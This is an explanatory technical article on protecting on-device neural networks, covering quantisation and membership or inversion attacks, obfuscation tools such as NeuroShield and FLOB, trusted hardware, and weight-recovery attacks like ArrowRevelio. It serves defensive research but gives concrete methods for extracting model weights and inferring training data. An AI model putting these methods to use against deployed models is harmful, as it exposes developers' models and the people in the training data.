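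Nobody can check every possible quantised model, so Aubinais and colleagues save versions of the network at several points during training, quantise each one and compare their losses. They assume that the closest competitors are among these versions.

On artificial data, the indicator ranked quantisers in much the same order as a trained attack did, with an average correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical order). Its ranking became stable after about 15 training runs, compared with about 150 for the trained attack. The networks were tiny, each with a single layer and 128 training records. In a more realistic test, the team fine-tuned small language models on descriptions of molecules. There, too, the quantised versions that were hardest and easiest to attack with LiRA were those that the indicator ranked as most and least secure.

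The team then applied the indicator to networks that predict properties of molecules. Quantisation to 2 bits or more preserved their performance but didn't improve privacy. Privacy improved at 1.58 bits, but the AUC fell by about 10%. The indicator only ranks quantisers, so a hospital couldn't use it to estimate what share of its patients an attacker could identify.

### Why the results differ

The studies agree on the precisions most products use. At 8 bits the risk hardly changes, and at 4 bits it usually falls a little or not at all. The studies disagree about 2 bits and below. Fu and colleagues found that quantisation at this level improved privacy but ruined the networks, whereas the networks in *Bits for Privacy* often remained useful.

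The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues rounded only the weights. Both teams tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but the other study also rounded the activations to the same low precision. At 2 bits, each value passed between layers could then take only four levels, and each layer added its own error to the errors it received. With full-precision activations, a layer can still combine many coarse weights into a finely graded result.

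This explanation fits the evidence, but neither team tested it directly by running the same attack on both kinds of network. One team also measured accuracy on training images and the other on new images, so their figures are not comparable.

The molecule networks show no privacy gain at 2 bits, while LiRA became less successful against 2-bit image classifiers. Both findings can be true because the indicator concerns the best possible attack, and LiRA could become less effective while a better attack did not. The different networks and quantisers may also fully explain the difference in results.

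It matters more to a developer whether quantisation rounds the activations as well as the weights than how many bits it uses. Integer-only products round both, so the encouraging results for 1.58-bit weights don't apply to them.

### Does quantisation stop model inversion?

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, tried model inversion on networks that recognise people by their faces, palms or irises. This is the kind of attack that failed on SafetyCore's model. Their main attacks search for an image that the network recognises as a chosen person, using only the network's labels or confidence scores. The attacker has images of other people to learn from. An attempt counts as a success only if a separately trained network also recognises the image as that person.

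Quantising a network's weights could in principle make its outputs reveal more about the training data. Rounding a stored value can't add information about the input that produced it, but Liu and Zhu point out that this rule of information theory doesn't apply here. Rounding weights changes the calculation itself, so the new network's outputs need not be a coarser copy of the old ones.

What they can prove is a limit on the change in either direction. If the total rounding error can move the output probabilities by at most G on average, and the network has M classes, the information that its predictions carry about the input changes by at most

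2 × [G ln(M − 1) − G ln G − (1 − G) ln(1 − G)]

as long as G is no larger than 1 − 1/M. In an idealised case with 50 classes and G = 2/(2ᵇ − 1) for b bits, the limit is about 0.15 at 8 bits and 1.82 at 4 bits, in units where the largest possible information is 3.91. So 8 bits can't change much in this case, while 4 bits might.

Measurements on the palm network are consistent with this. Its predictions carried 3.769 units of information at full precision and about the same at 8 and 6 bits. At 4 bits, they carried 3.254 units when only the weights were rounded and 2.656 when the activations were rounded too. This is the best direct evidence that rounding activations has a large effect of its own, although it comes from a different task than the membership studies.

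The success of the actual attacks depended heavily on the type of image. The table shows results for RL-MIA, an attack that uses confidence scores, against networks with 4-bit weights and activations and no special protection.

| Images | Accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 78.98% → 74.40% | 57.92% → 53.58% |
| Palms | 99.01% → 60.10% | 54.00% → 32.00% |
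| Irises | 95.20% → 21.33% | 90.67% → 34.00% |

Liu and Zhu suggest that palm lines and iris textures depend on fine local detail, which low precision damages more than the broader features of a face. The iris network leaked less mainly because it could no longer recognise people.

Lower precision didn't always reduce the risk. Against the palm network, a label-only attack called BREP-MI succeeded for 20% of people at full precision, 30% at 8 bits, 18% at 6 bits and 20% at 4 bits. The test included only 50 people, so each one accounts for two percentage points, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

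An attack that needs gradients failed completely on 8-bit palm networks, because rounding operators give a gradient of zero or none at all. This protects a shipped model only weakly, because tools such as REOM can restore the gradients.

### A quantiser designed for privacy

Liu and Zhu also propose a method that restores a quantised network's accuracy without restoring all of its leakage. It works on a finished network in three steps.

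1. It estimates how much rounding each layer would harm recognition. For every weight, it multiplies the squared rounding error by the average squared gradient, so errors in sensitive weights count for more.
2. It gives sensitive layers more bits and others fewer, within a fixed average.
3. It adjusts the scales and decides whether to round each weight up or down. The aim is to classify correctly and imitate the original network. A penalty applies if the typical outputs for different people move further apart than they were just after quantisation, since an attacker could use that separation.

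With 4 bits throughout, the palm network's accuracy recovered from 61.58% to 96.55%. RL-MIA succeeded for 26% of people, down from 54% at full precision, and BREP-MI for 12%, down from 20%. On irises, accuracy at the same precision recovered to 92.67%, but RL-MIA still succeeded for 86.67% of people, four points lower than at full precision.

Most of the palm network's improvement against RL-MIA came from ordinary 4-bit quantisation with careful tuning rather than from the privacy penalties. In a separate comparison, a palm network tuned only for accuracy also reached 96.55%, and RL-MIA succeeded against it 28% of the time. Adding all the penalties reduced this to 24%, a difference of two people. The penalties had a larger effect on BREP-MI, whose success rate fell from 24% to 10%. The researchers chose the final version of each network by its accuracy on the test images, so the accuracy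 figures may be slightly too high.

Combining the method with a filter that alters the output probabilities gave further protection in some cases. For an iris network with an average of 4.5 bits, the filter cut BREP-MI's success from 63.33% to 37.33%, but also cut the network's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%. For another version, it increased RL-MIA's success from 81.33% to 88%. The filter can protect a model behind an online service, but anyone who has the model file can run the network without it.

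### When two versions reveal more than one

Companies often offer a full-size model online and put a compressed version on phones. An attacker who can query both can learn at least as much about the training data as from either alone, because they can ignore one. They may learn more, since the difference between the two models' answers is also evidence.

Suppose three records have these losses:

| Record | Original model | Compressed model |
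|---|---|---|
| A, memorised in training | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| B, easy, never in training | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| C, harder, never in training | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The original model alone can't separate A from B, and the compressed model alone can't separate A from C. Comparing the two models identifies A, because its loss rose by 0.25 while the losses of the others rose by 0.02. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. When Fu and colleagues reduced MobileNetV2 to 4 bits, its accuracy fell more on training images than on new ones, which narrowed the gap between the two considerably.

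*CompLeak*, a study presented at USENIX Security in 2026, tested this idea on pruning, quantisation and weight clustering, which makes groups of weights share one value. Liu and Zhu cite it as showing that information from both the original and compressed versions can strengthen membership inference. Fu and colleagues report that existing attacks that use only one version worked about equally well on 8-bit and full-precision models. Having both versions probably helps an attacker little at 8 bits, because their outputs are nearly the same.

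The danger is greatest when an attacker can only query the original model but has the quantised version as a file. Someone who already has the original weights can usually quantise them, so a published 4-bit copy gives them no new information. This is not true if the developer retrained or calibrated the quantised model on private records, because it then contains information that the original does not.

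### Can rounding bring back what a model has unlearned?

A company may have to remove a person's data or a particular fact from a finished model. Retraining the model without that information is expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights, usually by small amounts to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. If the company then quantises the model, rounding can undo some of those adjustments.

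Suppose unlearning changes the sensor network's weight of 0.523 to 0.48. At 4 bits, with a step of 0.17, the original weight gives 0.523 / 0.17 ≈ 3.08 and the new one gives 0.48 / 0.17 ≈ 2.82. Both round to 3, so both weights become 0.51, and the quantised file is the same as if nothing had been removed. At 8 bits, with a step of 0.01, the weights become 0.52 and 0.48, so the change remains.

A change smaller than half a step can still alter a weight's rounded value. At 4 bits, values from 0.425 to 0.595 round to 0.51, so moving the weight from 0.523 to 0.60 would take it across a boundary, although the change of 0.077 is less than half a step. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, the share that crosses one is roughly the size of the change divided by the step. For a typical change of 0.002, this is about 1% of the weights at 4 bits and 20% at 8 bits.

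The few weights that cross a rounding boundary jump by a whole step, far more than unlearning moved them. The 4-bit model is therefore nearly the same as the one the company would have shipped without unlearning. This arithmetic isn't enough to predict how much of the removed information comes back, because that depends on which weights cross a boundary and what they do in the model.

Larger adjustments are more likely to survive rounding, but they also put the model's other abilities at greater risk. Retraining without the data avoids the problem because there are no old values for rounding to restore. A company that uses unlearning instead should test the quantised file it releases at each precision, because the full-precision model could pass even though the 4-bit version still contains the information.

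## Can obfuscation hide the model?

Obfuscation can hide much of a compiled network's architecture from existing decompilers. It is much less effective at hiding the weights, because the processor needs them, or equivalent numbers, in memory to calculate an answer.

Software companies have long used general-purpose obfuscators to protect ordinary programs. Zhong and colleagues tested whether these also protect compiled networks. They compiled three image classifiers, two text models and a protein-sequence model with TVM, then ran the results through four obfuscators: Fusor, OLLVM, Tigress and Loki. They attacked the protected programs with an extended version of BTD, the decompiler that records a program as it runs. The attack recovered the type and dimensions of 98.5% of the operator functions.

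DnD, which reads the code without running it, did worse. On the image classifiers, it recovered every function under Fusor and none under the other three tools. General obfuscators can therefore stop an analyst who never runs the program, but the owner of a phone or camera can usually run it.

### Why general-purpose obfuscators fail

The four tools combine four techniques in different ways.

**False branches.** Fusor, OLLVM and Tigress add conditions that look complicated but always give the same result, and put meaningless code in the branch that never runs. Someone reading the code has to consider both branches, but a single run with any input follows the real one. Most of these conditions use integers. Those that use floating-point numbers usually test whether two values are exactly equal, which rounding makes very unlikely. An analyst can search for that pattern. False branches leave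 the nested loops intact, which is why DnD could still read Fusor's programs.

OLLVM flattens control flow by cutting a function into small pieces and putting them all inside one large loop. A new variable determines which piece runs next, as *Control-flow Flattening Preserves the Constant-Time Policy (Extended Version)* (2020) explains. The four nested loops of a convolution disappear, so DnD can't match them. At run time, the pieces still execute in their original order, with some bookkeeping in between. BTD's taint analysis discards the bookkeeping because it doesn't contribute to the output.

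Tigress and Loki use virtualisation, which translates the program into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to execute them. Taint analysis filters out most of the interpreter's work, but the recordings of the program's execution become enormous. All 24 failures in the 1,648 attempts came from Tigress versions of the two largest models, whose recordings exceeded the researchers' one-terabyte limit.

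**Mixed Boolean arithmetic** disguises code by mixing integer arithmetic with bit operations. OLLVM and Loki both use it, but it doesn't change an unquantised network's floating-point calculations.

The stronger tools slow the attacker down. Tigress raised the attack time for the three image classifiers from 38 minutes to 6.7 days, a factor of about 250. But it also made the classifiers 194 to 258 times slower, and users face that delay every time the network runs, while the attacker waits only once. Loki slowed the two smallest models by a factor of more than 1,700, and the larger ones didn't finish, so its results cover only ten functions.

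FlatD (2025) adapts control-flow flattening to compiled networks. Control flow that is harder to untangle should help against DnD, but it would not by itself stop an analyst who records the instructions as they execute.

### How NeuroShield disguises a compiled network

Zhong and colleagues then built NeuroShield, a modified version of TVM that changes the network before compiling it to machine code. Its three parts each target a pattern that decompilers use.

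Flexible fusion puts several complex operators into one function, whereas TVM normally allows only one. NeuroShield can combine up to three convolutions or similar operators, along with the simple operators between them. This reduced the three image classifiers from 82 functions to 33. BTD is designed for functions with at most one complex operator, and it recovered only four of the 33.

Fake operators make the path through the code depend on the input. The values inside a trained network usually stay within a limited range, which NeuroShield measures by running the training data through the network. Suppose that the second value in the small sensor network, before the ReLU, always lay between −0.5 and 1.2. NeuroShield could then replace the ReLU with three alternatives:

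- below −0.5, a fake addition
- from −0.5 to 1.2, the real ReLU
- above 1.2, a fake fully connected operator.

The readings (1, 1) give 0.487, so the program runs the real ReLU. But Zhong and colleagues' attack fills each function's input with random numbers, which works on ordinary compiled networks because they run the same code for any input. Random readings of (10, 1) would give 5.194, so the program would run the fake operator and the analyst would record it as part of the network.

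If each of three fused operators has two fakes, a function has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible paths. The fakes need weights to look convincing, so NeuroShield points them at random places in the model's real weights, which adds almost nothing to the stored parameters.

An analyst could also try to work out, without running the code, which branches are impossible. Zhong and colleagues tried this on four models, giving the symbolic-execution tool angr five days for each. It resolved 82 of the 87 functions that Fusor had protected, but only one of the 34 that NeuroShield had protected. The tool can't discard either branch of a NeuroShield comparison because both are possible, whereas one branch of a Fusor equality test practically never runs.

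The third part changes the loop order to delay each complete output value. On its own, it caused none of BTD's function recoveries to fail, but it made the attack take about three to four times as long.

### How well it works

The table shows how many functions the extended BTD attack recovered. Fusion reduces the number of functions, so the totals differ.

| Protection | Image classifiers | Text and protein models |
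|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
| Fusor | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
| OLLVM | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
| Tigress | 82 of 82 | 440 of 464 |
| Loki | 5 of 5 (one model) | 5 of 5 (one model) |
| NeuroShield, fusion only | 4 of 33 | 265 of 426 |
| NeuroShield, complete | 1 of 33 (3.03%) | 201 of 426 (47.18%) |

NeuroShield protects language models less well mainly because it can fuse fewer of their operators. It can't merge an operator into the next one if other parts of the network also use its output. This happens often in transformers, the usual architecture for language models, where several calculations use the same values and shortcuts carry values past whole groups of operators. Fusion therefore reduced the number of functions in the text and protein models only from 464 to 426. NeuroShield inserts its fakes into fused functions, so less fusion also leaves fewer good places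 for them.

The limit on complex operators may have contributed too. Zhong and colleagues allowed only two per function in the transformers, because the models ran too slowly with more.

Many of the recovered functions are simple connections, such as the addition of two branches, so the 47.18% doesn't mean that an attacker recovers half of the important calculations. But these connections show how the network fits together, and an attacker who recognises a published transformer design from them could guess much of the rest.

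NeuroShield adds far less overhead than virtualisation. The protected models took 7.8% to 36.1% longer to run and used 2.9% to 42.2% more working memory. The program code grew to as much as three times its original size, but code is a small part of a compiled network. The protein model's code had the largest relative increase, yet it grew by only about 0.5 megabytes, compared with 30 megabytes of weights.

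The fake operators can also cause wrong answers, because the program runs one whenever a legitimate input produces a value outside the measured range. The protein model's accuracy on test data fell from 89.31% to 85.96%, probably because only 4,674 training examples were available to measure the ranges. The other five models lost at most 0.46 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening each range by about 50%, though this presumably also makes an analyst's random input more likely to take the real path.

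### What an attacker with real inputs could do

An attacker can avoid the fake operators by giving the network a normal input. Zhong and colleagues discuss this attack but don't test it. They argue that attackers rarely know what a valid input looks like, because other software often processes the data before it reaches the compiled network.

That argument is reasonable for a network on a server but weak for a phone app. The phone's owner can take a photograph, let the app prepare it, and record what each function receives. Nearly every value would then fall within its normal range, and the program would run the real operators. The fakes would offer little protection, and the attacker would mainly face fusion. Against fusion alone, the existing attack already recovered 62% of the functions in the text and protein models.

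Fusion alone worked well against BTD on the image classifiers, but BTD was written for functions with one complex operator. NeuroShield's source code is public, so an attacker could study its rules and write a decompiler that looks for several operators per function. Zhong and colleagues point out that separating code without function boundaries is a well-known hard problem. Such a decompiler would therefore be difficult to build, but the experiments don't show how difficult. The 3.03% is good evidence of protection against the decompilers of 2022 and 2023, but much weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who knows how NeuroShield works.

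### Mixed Boolean arithmetic for floating-point numbers

*Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends bit-operation identities to the arithmetic that produces a network's output. Its tool, FLOB, converts floating-point numbers to large integers, does the disguised calculation on those, and converts the result back.

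In one of the paper's examples, FLOB replaces the addition a + b with

(((r AND a) XOR b) OR a) + ((NOT (b XOR a)) AND b)

where r is an arbitrary number that makes the expression look more complicated but doesn't affect the result. The first part always equals a OR b, and the second equals a AND b. Their sum is a + b, because OR counts each bit that occurs in either number once, and AND adds the shared bits a second time.

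For example, multiplying 2.5 and 0.75 by 4 gives the integers 10 and 3, or 1010 and 0011 in binary. With r = 6, the first part is 1011 (11) and the second is 0010 (2). Their sum is 13, and dividing by 4 gives 3.25, which equals 2.5 + 0.75.

FLOB also breaks each multiplication into shifts and additions so it can disguise those operations. To avoid extra rounding, it uses 2,240 bits for each number instead of the usual 64. All seven test models gave exactly the same outputs before and after protection.

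The extra bits and operations make FLOB very slow. With every floating-point operation protected, the models took 10 to 133 times as long to run, with an average of about 62. ResNet18 normally needed 15.6 milliseconds per image and would need at least 1.5 seconds with full protection. Protecting only 10% of the operations still made the models about 40 times slower on average, so developers can't avoid most of the slowdown by protecting a small random part of the code.

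BTD recovered only 4.51% of the functions that FLOB had protected. Hu and colleagues report an improvement of more than 30 percentage points over NeuroShield, but the gap depends on how the results are averaged. With NeuroShield, the recovery rate is 25% if image classifiers and the other models are weighted equally, and 44% if all functions are.

The researchers also gave 200 disguised expressions to three tools that simplify mixed Boolean arithmetic. At FLOB's mildest setting, the tools solved 64.7%, 57.1% and 36.2% of the expressions, and stronger settings lowered these rates. Developers designed these tools mainly for integer code, so tools adapted to FLOB might do better.

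An attacker who knows FLOB might not need to simplify anything. In the paper's example, the program converts two ordinary floating-point numbers, adds them in obfuscated form and immediately converts the result back. An attacker who found the conversion routines could record 2.5 and 0.75 as inputs and 3.25 as the output, and recognise an addition. Hu and colleagues tested FLOB only against existing tools, so it is unclear how well FLOB would resist this approach.

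### Moving a converted model's secrets into the runtime

To hide what a converted model file lists openly, the group that later built REOM proposed changing the file and the runtime together. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, describe a tool that does this for TensorFlow Lite in five ways:

- It gives every operator a random name.
- It moves the weights from the file into the runtime's code.
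- It replaces the sizes of the operators' outputs with false ones.
- It adds connections that the runtime ignores.
- It adds operators that have no effect on the result.

In the small sensor network, the first layer's entry would have a name like "Tozwyu" instead of "fully connected", and it might give a false output size. It would no longer contain the integers 0, 255, 132 and 56. The app would come with a modified runtime whose Tozwyu function contains the weights and does the correct calculation. Operators of the same type get different names, so the names don't show that they are related.

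In tests on ten models, obfuscation left the outputs exactly the same, slowed the models by about 1%, and raised memory use by about 20%. The runtime needs separate code for each renamed operator, so the total size grew by 3 to 60 megabytes, depending on the model.

This protects well against someone who has only the file, because the weights are no longer in it. It should also defeat REOM, which needs either a known operator type or a similar name. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) disguises the weights before using the same kind of packaging, and notes that an attacker would then have to reverse-engineer the runtime.

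An attacker can recover an obfuscated model by running the app. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *DynaMO* with DLModelExplorer, an attack on their own earlier scheme. The tool looks up each operator's random name in the runtime to find the function that implements it. TensorFlow Lite is open source, so the attacker knows which routine prepares the weights and can copy them as it runs. To find fake operators, the tool makes each operator in turn pass its input on unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, the operator is fake. The tool then identifies the real operators from the sizes of their inputs, weights and outputs, or by trying known operators until one reproduces the recorded output.

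On the same ten models, DLModelExplorer extracted 98.76% of the weights, distinguished real operators from fake ones with 99.89% accuracy, and named 98.39% of the operators. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model. Unlike the tests of NeuroShield and FLOB, this attack came from people who knew exactly how the protection worked, and it removed nearly all of that protection.

### Why DynaMO's scaled weights still work

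DynaMO is the group's defense against its own attack. It multiplies the weights of one operator by a secret number and divides those of a later operator by the same number. The two changes cancel out, so the program never has to restore the original weights.

For example, suppose that before quantisation a developer halves the weights and biases in the first layer of the small network and doubles the two weights in the last layer. For the readings (1, 1), the two values between the layers are 0.225 and 0.2435 instead of 0.45 and 0.487. The score is 4 × 0.225 + 2 × 0.2435 − 0.3 = 1.087, the same as before. An attacker who copies the weights while the program runs gets −0.40 for the first weight instead of −0.80.

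Some networks limit the output of a ReLU to 6, which makes scaling harder. A value of 8 should become 6, but if DynaMO has halved it to 4, it passes through unchanged. An added operator therefore doubles it back to 8 and applies the limit again. The secret number has to be less than 1. Otherwise, a value of 4 could be doubled to 8, cut to 6, and then halved to 3.

DynaMO's added operators affect the result, so removing one changes the output, and DLModelExplorer can't recognise these operators as fake. Zhou and colleagues report much better protection than earlier schemes, with negligible overhead. Hu and colleagues object that DynaMO can protect only linear operations, although networks also contain many nonlinear ones, such as softmax.

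A more serious problem is that the disguised weights form a working model. An attacker who copies all of them, along with the added operators, has a network with the same outputs and gradients as the original. For the first reading, the gradient is 4 × (−0.40) + 2 × 0.2615 = −1.077, as it was before scaling. Adversarial examples would therefore be just as easy to make.

The researchers' measure of successful extraction misses this because it counts weights as extracted only if they are almost identical to the originals, so −0.40 would count as a failed extraction. DynaMO hides the original weights, which could hinder an attack that tries to reconstruct training records from the weights' exact values, but it would not stop someone who only wants to use the model.

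### Replacing the model file with code

The same group has also tried removing the model file. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, which extracts the parts of TensorFlow Lite that a given network needs and combines them into a C++ program. The developer compiles this program and ships it without a separate model file or general-purpose runtime.

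This protection also makes the model faster, because the program doesn't have to read a graph or choose between versions of an operator. In tests on 11 models, including GPT-2, inference ran 21.8% faster on ordinary PC processors and 24.3% faster on Arm processors. Memory use fell by 68.8% and 36.0%, respectively.

CustomDLCoder turns a converted model into a compiled one, so tools that search an app for model files would find nothing, and REOM would have nothing to convert. But the program still needs the weights. BTD and NeuroDeX are built for code from other compilers, so an attacker would have to adapt them. The operators' code comes from an open-source library, though, so an attacker could compile the same operators and compare them with the program's code, much as DnD does with its templates. CustomDLCoder's developers propose adding ordinary code obfuscation, but the results for OLLVM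 and Tigress suggest that this would help mainly against static analysis.

### A different model for every device

Obfuscation can also limit the damage after someone extracts a model that many devices share, such as SafetyCore's. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a tool called VeilNN to give each user a slightly different model.

VeilNN adds groups of values whose effects cancel out. In the small network, for example, it could add two identical values to the hidden layer and multiply them by 3 and −3 in the next layer. It then changes the weights slightly and splits, merges or adds layers, so each copy has its own structure. Unlike DynaMO, it doesn't preserve the model's calculation exactly, although the researchers report comparable accuracy.

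An attacker can still extract the copy on their own phone and fool it, but the same altered pictures should work less often on other devices. Across four types of attack, VeilNN reduced the success rate on other devices by 49.19% on average and by 81.19% at best. This helps protect other users, but it does little for a company that wants to keep its model secret, because an attacker who extracts any one copy has a model that does the same job.

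### Hiding the structure and hiding the weights

A developer can make an architecture hard to read because a processor can execute the instructions for a convolution without anything identifying them as one. Weights are harder to hide because their values determine the result. A program can move them, scale them or combine them with other numbers, but it must eventually use equivalent values.

The low recovery rates for NeuroShield and FLOB are therefore weak evidence that the weights are hidden, because both rates count operator functions. Neither tool is designed to hide the stored numbers. NeuroShield leaves them in one continuous buffer, and FLOB's example reads ordinary floating-point numbers before disguising the addition. An attacker who can't identify the operators may not know how to arrange the weights, which makes them less useful. But if the network follows a published design,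 such as MobileNet, the attacker could get the layout from a public copy and fill in the numbers.

Protecting the weights better would require keeping some information out of the attacker's reach, for example in trusted hardware. Even then, the disguised weights can contain clues to the transformation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes Collapse, an attack designed to undo such a transformation. It matches up columns of the disguised weights, estimates the hidden calculation that changed them, and works out the columns' original order. In tests on BERT, the attack made progress at every stage.

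Copies made by using Collapse against another scheme, O_ext, were on average no more accurate than copies made without the disguised weights. The paper calls this result "empirical and attack-specific". This test is more demanding than running an older decompiler on a new kind of code, but a different attack might still succeed.

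## Can encryption or trusted hardware hide the model?

Encryption hides a model in storage, but the app has to decrypt it before the device can run it. Trusted hardware can keep the device owner from reading the decrypted model if the whole calculation stays inside the protected area. That is too slow on most phones and laptops, so researchers have designed faster schemes that run part of the calculation outside. Other researchers have broken many of these schemes, usually by comparing the exposed part with a public model.

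### Encrypted model files

Apple's protection for Core ML models follows good practice by keeping the decryption key out of the app. According to Apple's developer documentation, a developer creates a key in Xcode, Apple's development software, which encrypts the model when it builds the app. Apple keeps the key on its servers, and the phone fetches it when the app first loads the model. Later loads also work offline. Core ML decrypts the model only in memory. Someone who unpacks the app therefore finds only the encrypted model. If the app contained the key, they could extract it and decrypt the model.

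The weak point is the decrypted copy of the model in memory. iOS normally stops one program from reading another's memory, which protects the copy from an ordinary user but not from someone who has taken control of the operating system. Huang and colleagues conclude that protection has to cover every form a model takes on the device, including its form after loading.

In a 2021 survey, Sun and colleagues analysed apps that protected their models. They ran the apps and, using simple methods, extracted models from 66% of them.

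DeMistify, a tool published in 2024, can run an Android app's model without needing the decrypted weights. It finds the code that loads and calls the model and turns it into a script that anyone can run, so the app's own code does the decryption. DeMistify could run the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps (83%). The team didn't limit its sample to encrypted models, so this percentage doesn't measure how often encryption fails. Both counts describe apps from 2024 or earlier.

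### Running the whole model in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor designed to keep the rest of the device, including the operating system, from reading its memory. Examples are Arm's TrustZone, which many phones have, and Intel's SGX. Besides isolation, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists remote attestation as a main property of TEEs. Remote attestation lets the hardware prove to a distant server which program it is running.

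*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can use this to deliver a model. The user's device downloads the encrypted model, the TEE proves its identity to the company's server, and the server sends the key directly into the TEE. The operating system never holds the key or the decrypted weights.

Running the model inside a TEE is difficult. TEEs on personal devices have little protected memory and usually can't use the graphics processor (GPU). On a laptop with SGX, Mao and colleagues could not fit the language models BERT and GPT-2 into the TEE. Even a TEE with enough memory is slow. *SpliTEE* (2026) compared a GPU with Intel's TDX, a TEE for server processors, and found the GPU 10 to 27 times faster at generating up to 800 tokens.

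Some newer GPUs have TEEs of their own. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that protected mode on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs slows most language-model queries by less than 7%. But these are data-centre chips, which phones and ordinary laptops don't have.

### Keeping only some layers inside

Some systems save time by running most layers on the ordinary GPU and keeping a few in the TEE. DarkneTZ (2020) protects the last layers, while others protect the first or middle ones.

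If a developer hides only the last layer of the small sensor network, an attacker can still calculate that layer's inputs from the exposed first layer and see the score. The attacker could then again use the three equations from earlier to find the last layer's weights and bias.

Larger layers have too many weights for this, but the attacker can often learn about them from a public model. Many companies fine-tune a public pretrained model, meaning they train it further on their own data, so the private weights stay close to the public ones.

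In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested existing ways of dividing a model into hidden and exposed layers. They combined the exposed layers with public weights for the hidden ones, then trained the result on a small amount of data. The divisions were much less safe than people had believed. Hiding more layers helped, but the best balance between safety and speed differed between models and datasets, so developers could not rely on a general rule.

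The same team proposed TEESlice, which separates public and private knowledge before training. The public model stays outside the TEE, unchanged, and the company trains small private additions that run inside it. An attacker who copies everything outside gets mostly what was already public. This approach requires a new round of training, which changes the model's accuracy. In tests by Mao and colleagues on small images, TEESlice lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 95.27% to 93.45% but raised that of an AlexNet from 82.18% to 84.72%.

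### Disguising the weights

The alternative is to send all the large matrix multiplications to the GPU but with disguised weights. The idea grew out of Slalom, a 2019 system that hides a user's input. If X is the input and W the weights, the TEE adds random numbers R to the input, the GPU calculates (X + R)W, and the TEE subtracts RW. The TEE has W, so it can compute RW before the input arrives. The GPU receives the weights undisguised, so Slalom doesn't protect the model.

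One could instead send W + R and subtract XR from the result. But the TEE doesn't know X in advance, and calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* calls this method secure but self-defeating. Practical schemes therefore use disguises that are cheap to remove, such as scaling and reordering the columns of the weight table:

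W̃ = W D Π

D multiplies each column by its own secret factor, and Π puts the columns in a secret order. The GPU returns XW̃, and the TEE reverses both changes.

In the first layer of the small network, the columns of W are (−0.80, 1.75) and (0.523, −0.236), one for each output. Suppose the TEE multiplies them by 2 and 4 and swaps them. The GPU receives (2.092, −0.944) and (−1.60, 3.50). For the readings (1, 1), the calculation goes as follows:

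1. The GPU multiplies the readings by the disguised columns and returns 1.148 and 1.90.
2. The TEE swaps these values back and divides them by 2 and 4, which gives 0.95 and 0.287.
3. The TEE adds the biases of −0.5 and 0.2 and applies the ReLU, which gives 0.45 and 0.487 as before.

As Mao and colleagues point out, a complete system also has to disguise the values between layers, or an attacker could solve for the weights in the same way.

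### Matching columns to a public model

Scaling and reordering leave the direction of each column unchanged. The exposed column (−1.60, 3.50) is twice as long as (−0.80, 1.75) but points the same way. ArrowMatch, an attack from the paper *Game of Arrows* (2025), uses the direction of each column to find its counterpart in the public model.

Suppose the company's column (−0.80, 1.75) started as (−0.75, 1.70) in the public model. An attacker can compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The public column has a similarity of 0.9999 with the exposed column (−1.60, 3.50) and −0.74 with the other exposed column, so it clearly matches the first. After ArrowMatch recovers the order of the columns, it sends some inputs to the model and uses the outputs to estimate the columns' lengths. Five widely used schemes were vulnerable to this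 attack.

The same paper proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret column v to every column:

W̃ = (W D + v qᵀ) Π

In the small network, let v be the sum of the two columns, (−0.277, 1.514), and let the multiples in the list q be 1 and 3. After scaling, masking and swapping, the GPU receives (1.261, 3.598) and (−1.877, 5.014). The first comes from (0.523, −0.236) but is almost at a right angle to it, so comparing directions no longer works.

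For the readings (1, 1), the GPU returns 4.859 and 3.137. The TEE multiplies the readings by v, which gives 1.237, and swaps the GPU's values back. It then subtracts 1 × 1.237 from the first and 3 × 1.237 from the second, which leaves 1.90 and 1.148. The remaining steps are as before. The only extra multiplication is by a single column. For BERT, removing the mask takes about 0.2% of the arithmetic that the protected multiplications would need inside the TEE.

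### How one shared mask broke ArrowCloak

The weakness is that every column uses the same v. Suppose each column holds three numbers and the mask changes only the third. Two private columns, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2), might appear as (2, 4, 37) and (9, 3, 56). An attacker who ignores the third number can see that (2, 4) is twice (1, 2) and (9, 3) is three times (3, 1).

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an attack called ArrowRevelio. A real mask can point in any direction, but it is large compared with the weights, so the exposed columns differ from one another mainly along the mask's direction. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds that direction. In the layers the team measured, the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

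The attack removes this direction from the exposed and public columns, then matches what remains. It estimates each column's scale and share of the mask, and reverses both. Because it calculates the final weights from the exposed columns, the copy keeps the company's fine-tuning. The table shows the results for three classifiers.

| Model and task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Same answer |
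|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, images in 100 classes | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, positive or negative reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, positive or negative reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

Across these and three other models, the attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns. It took under 12 seconds for BERT and worked without sending the protected model any inputs.

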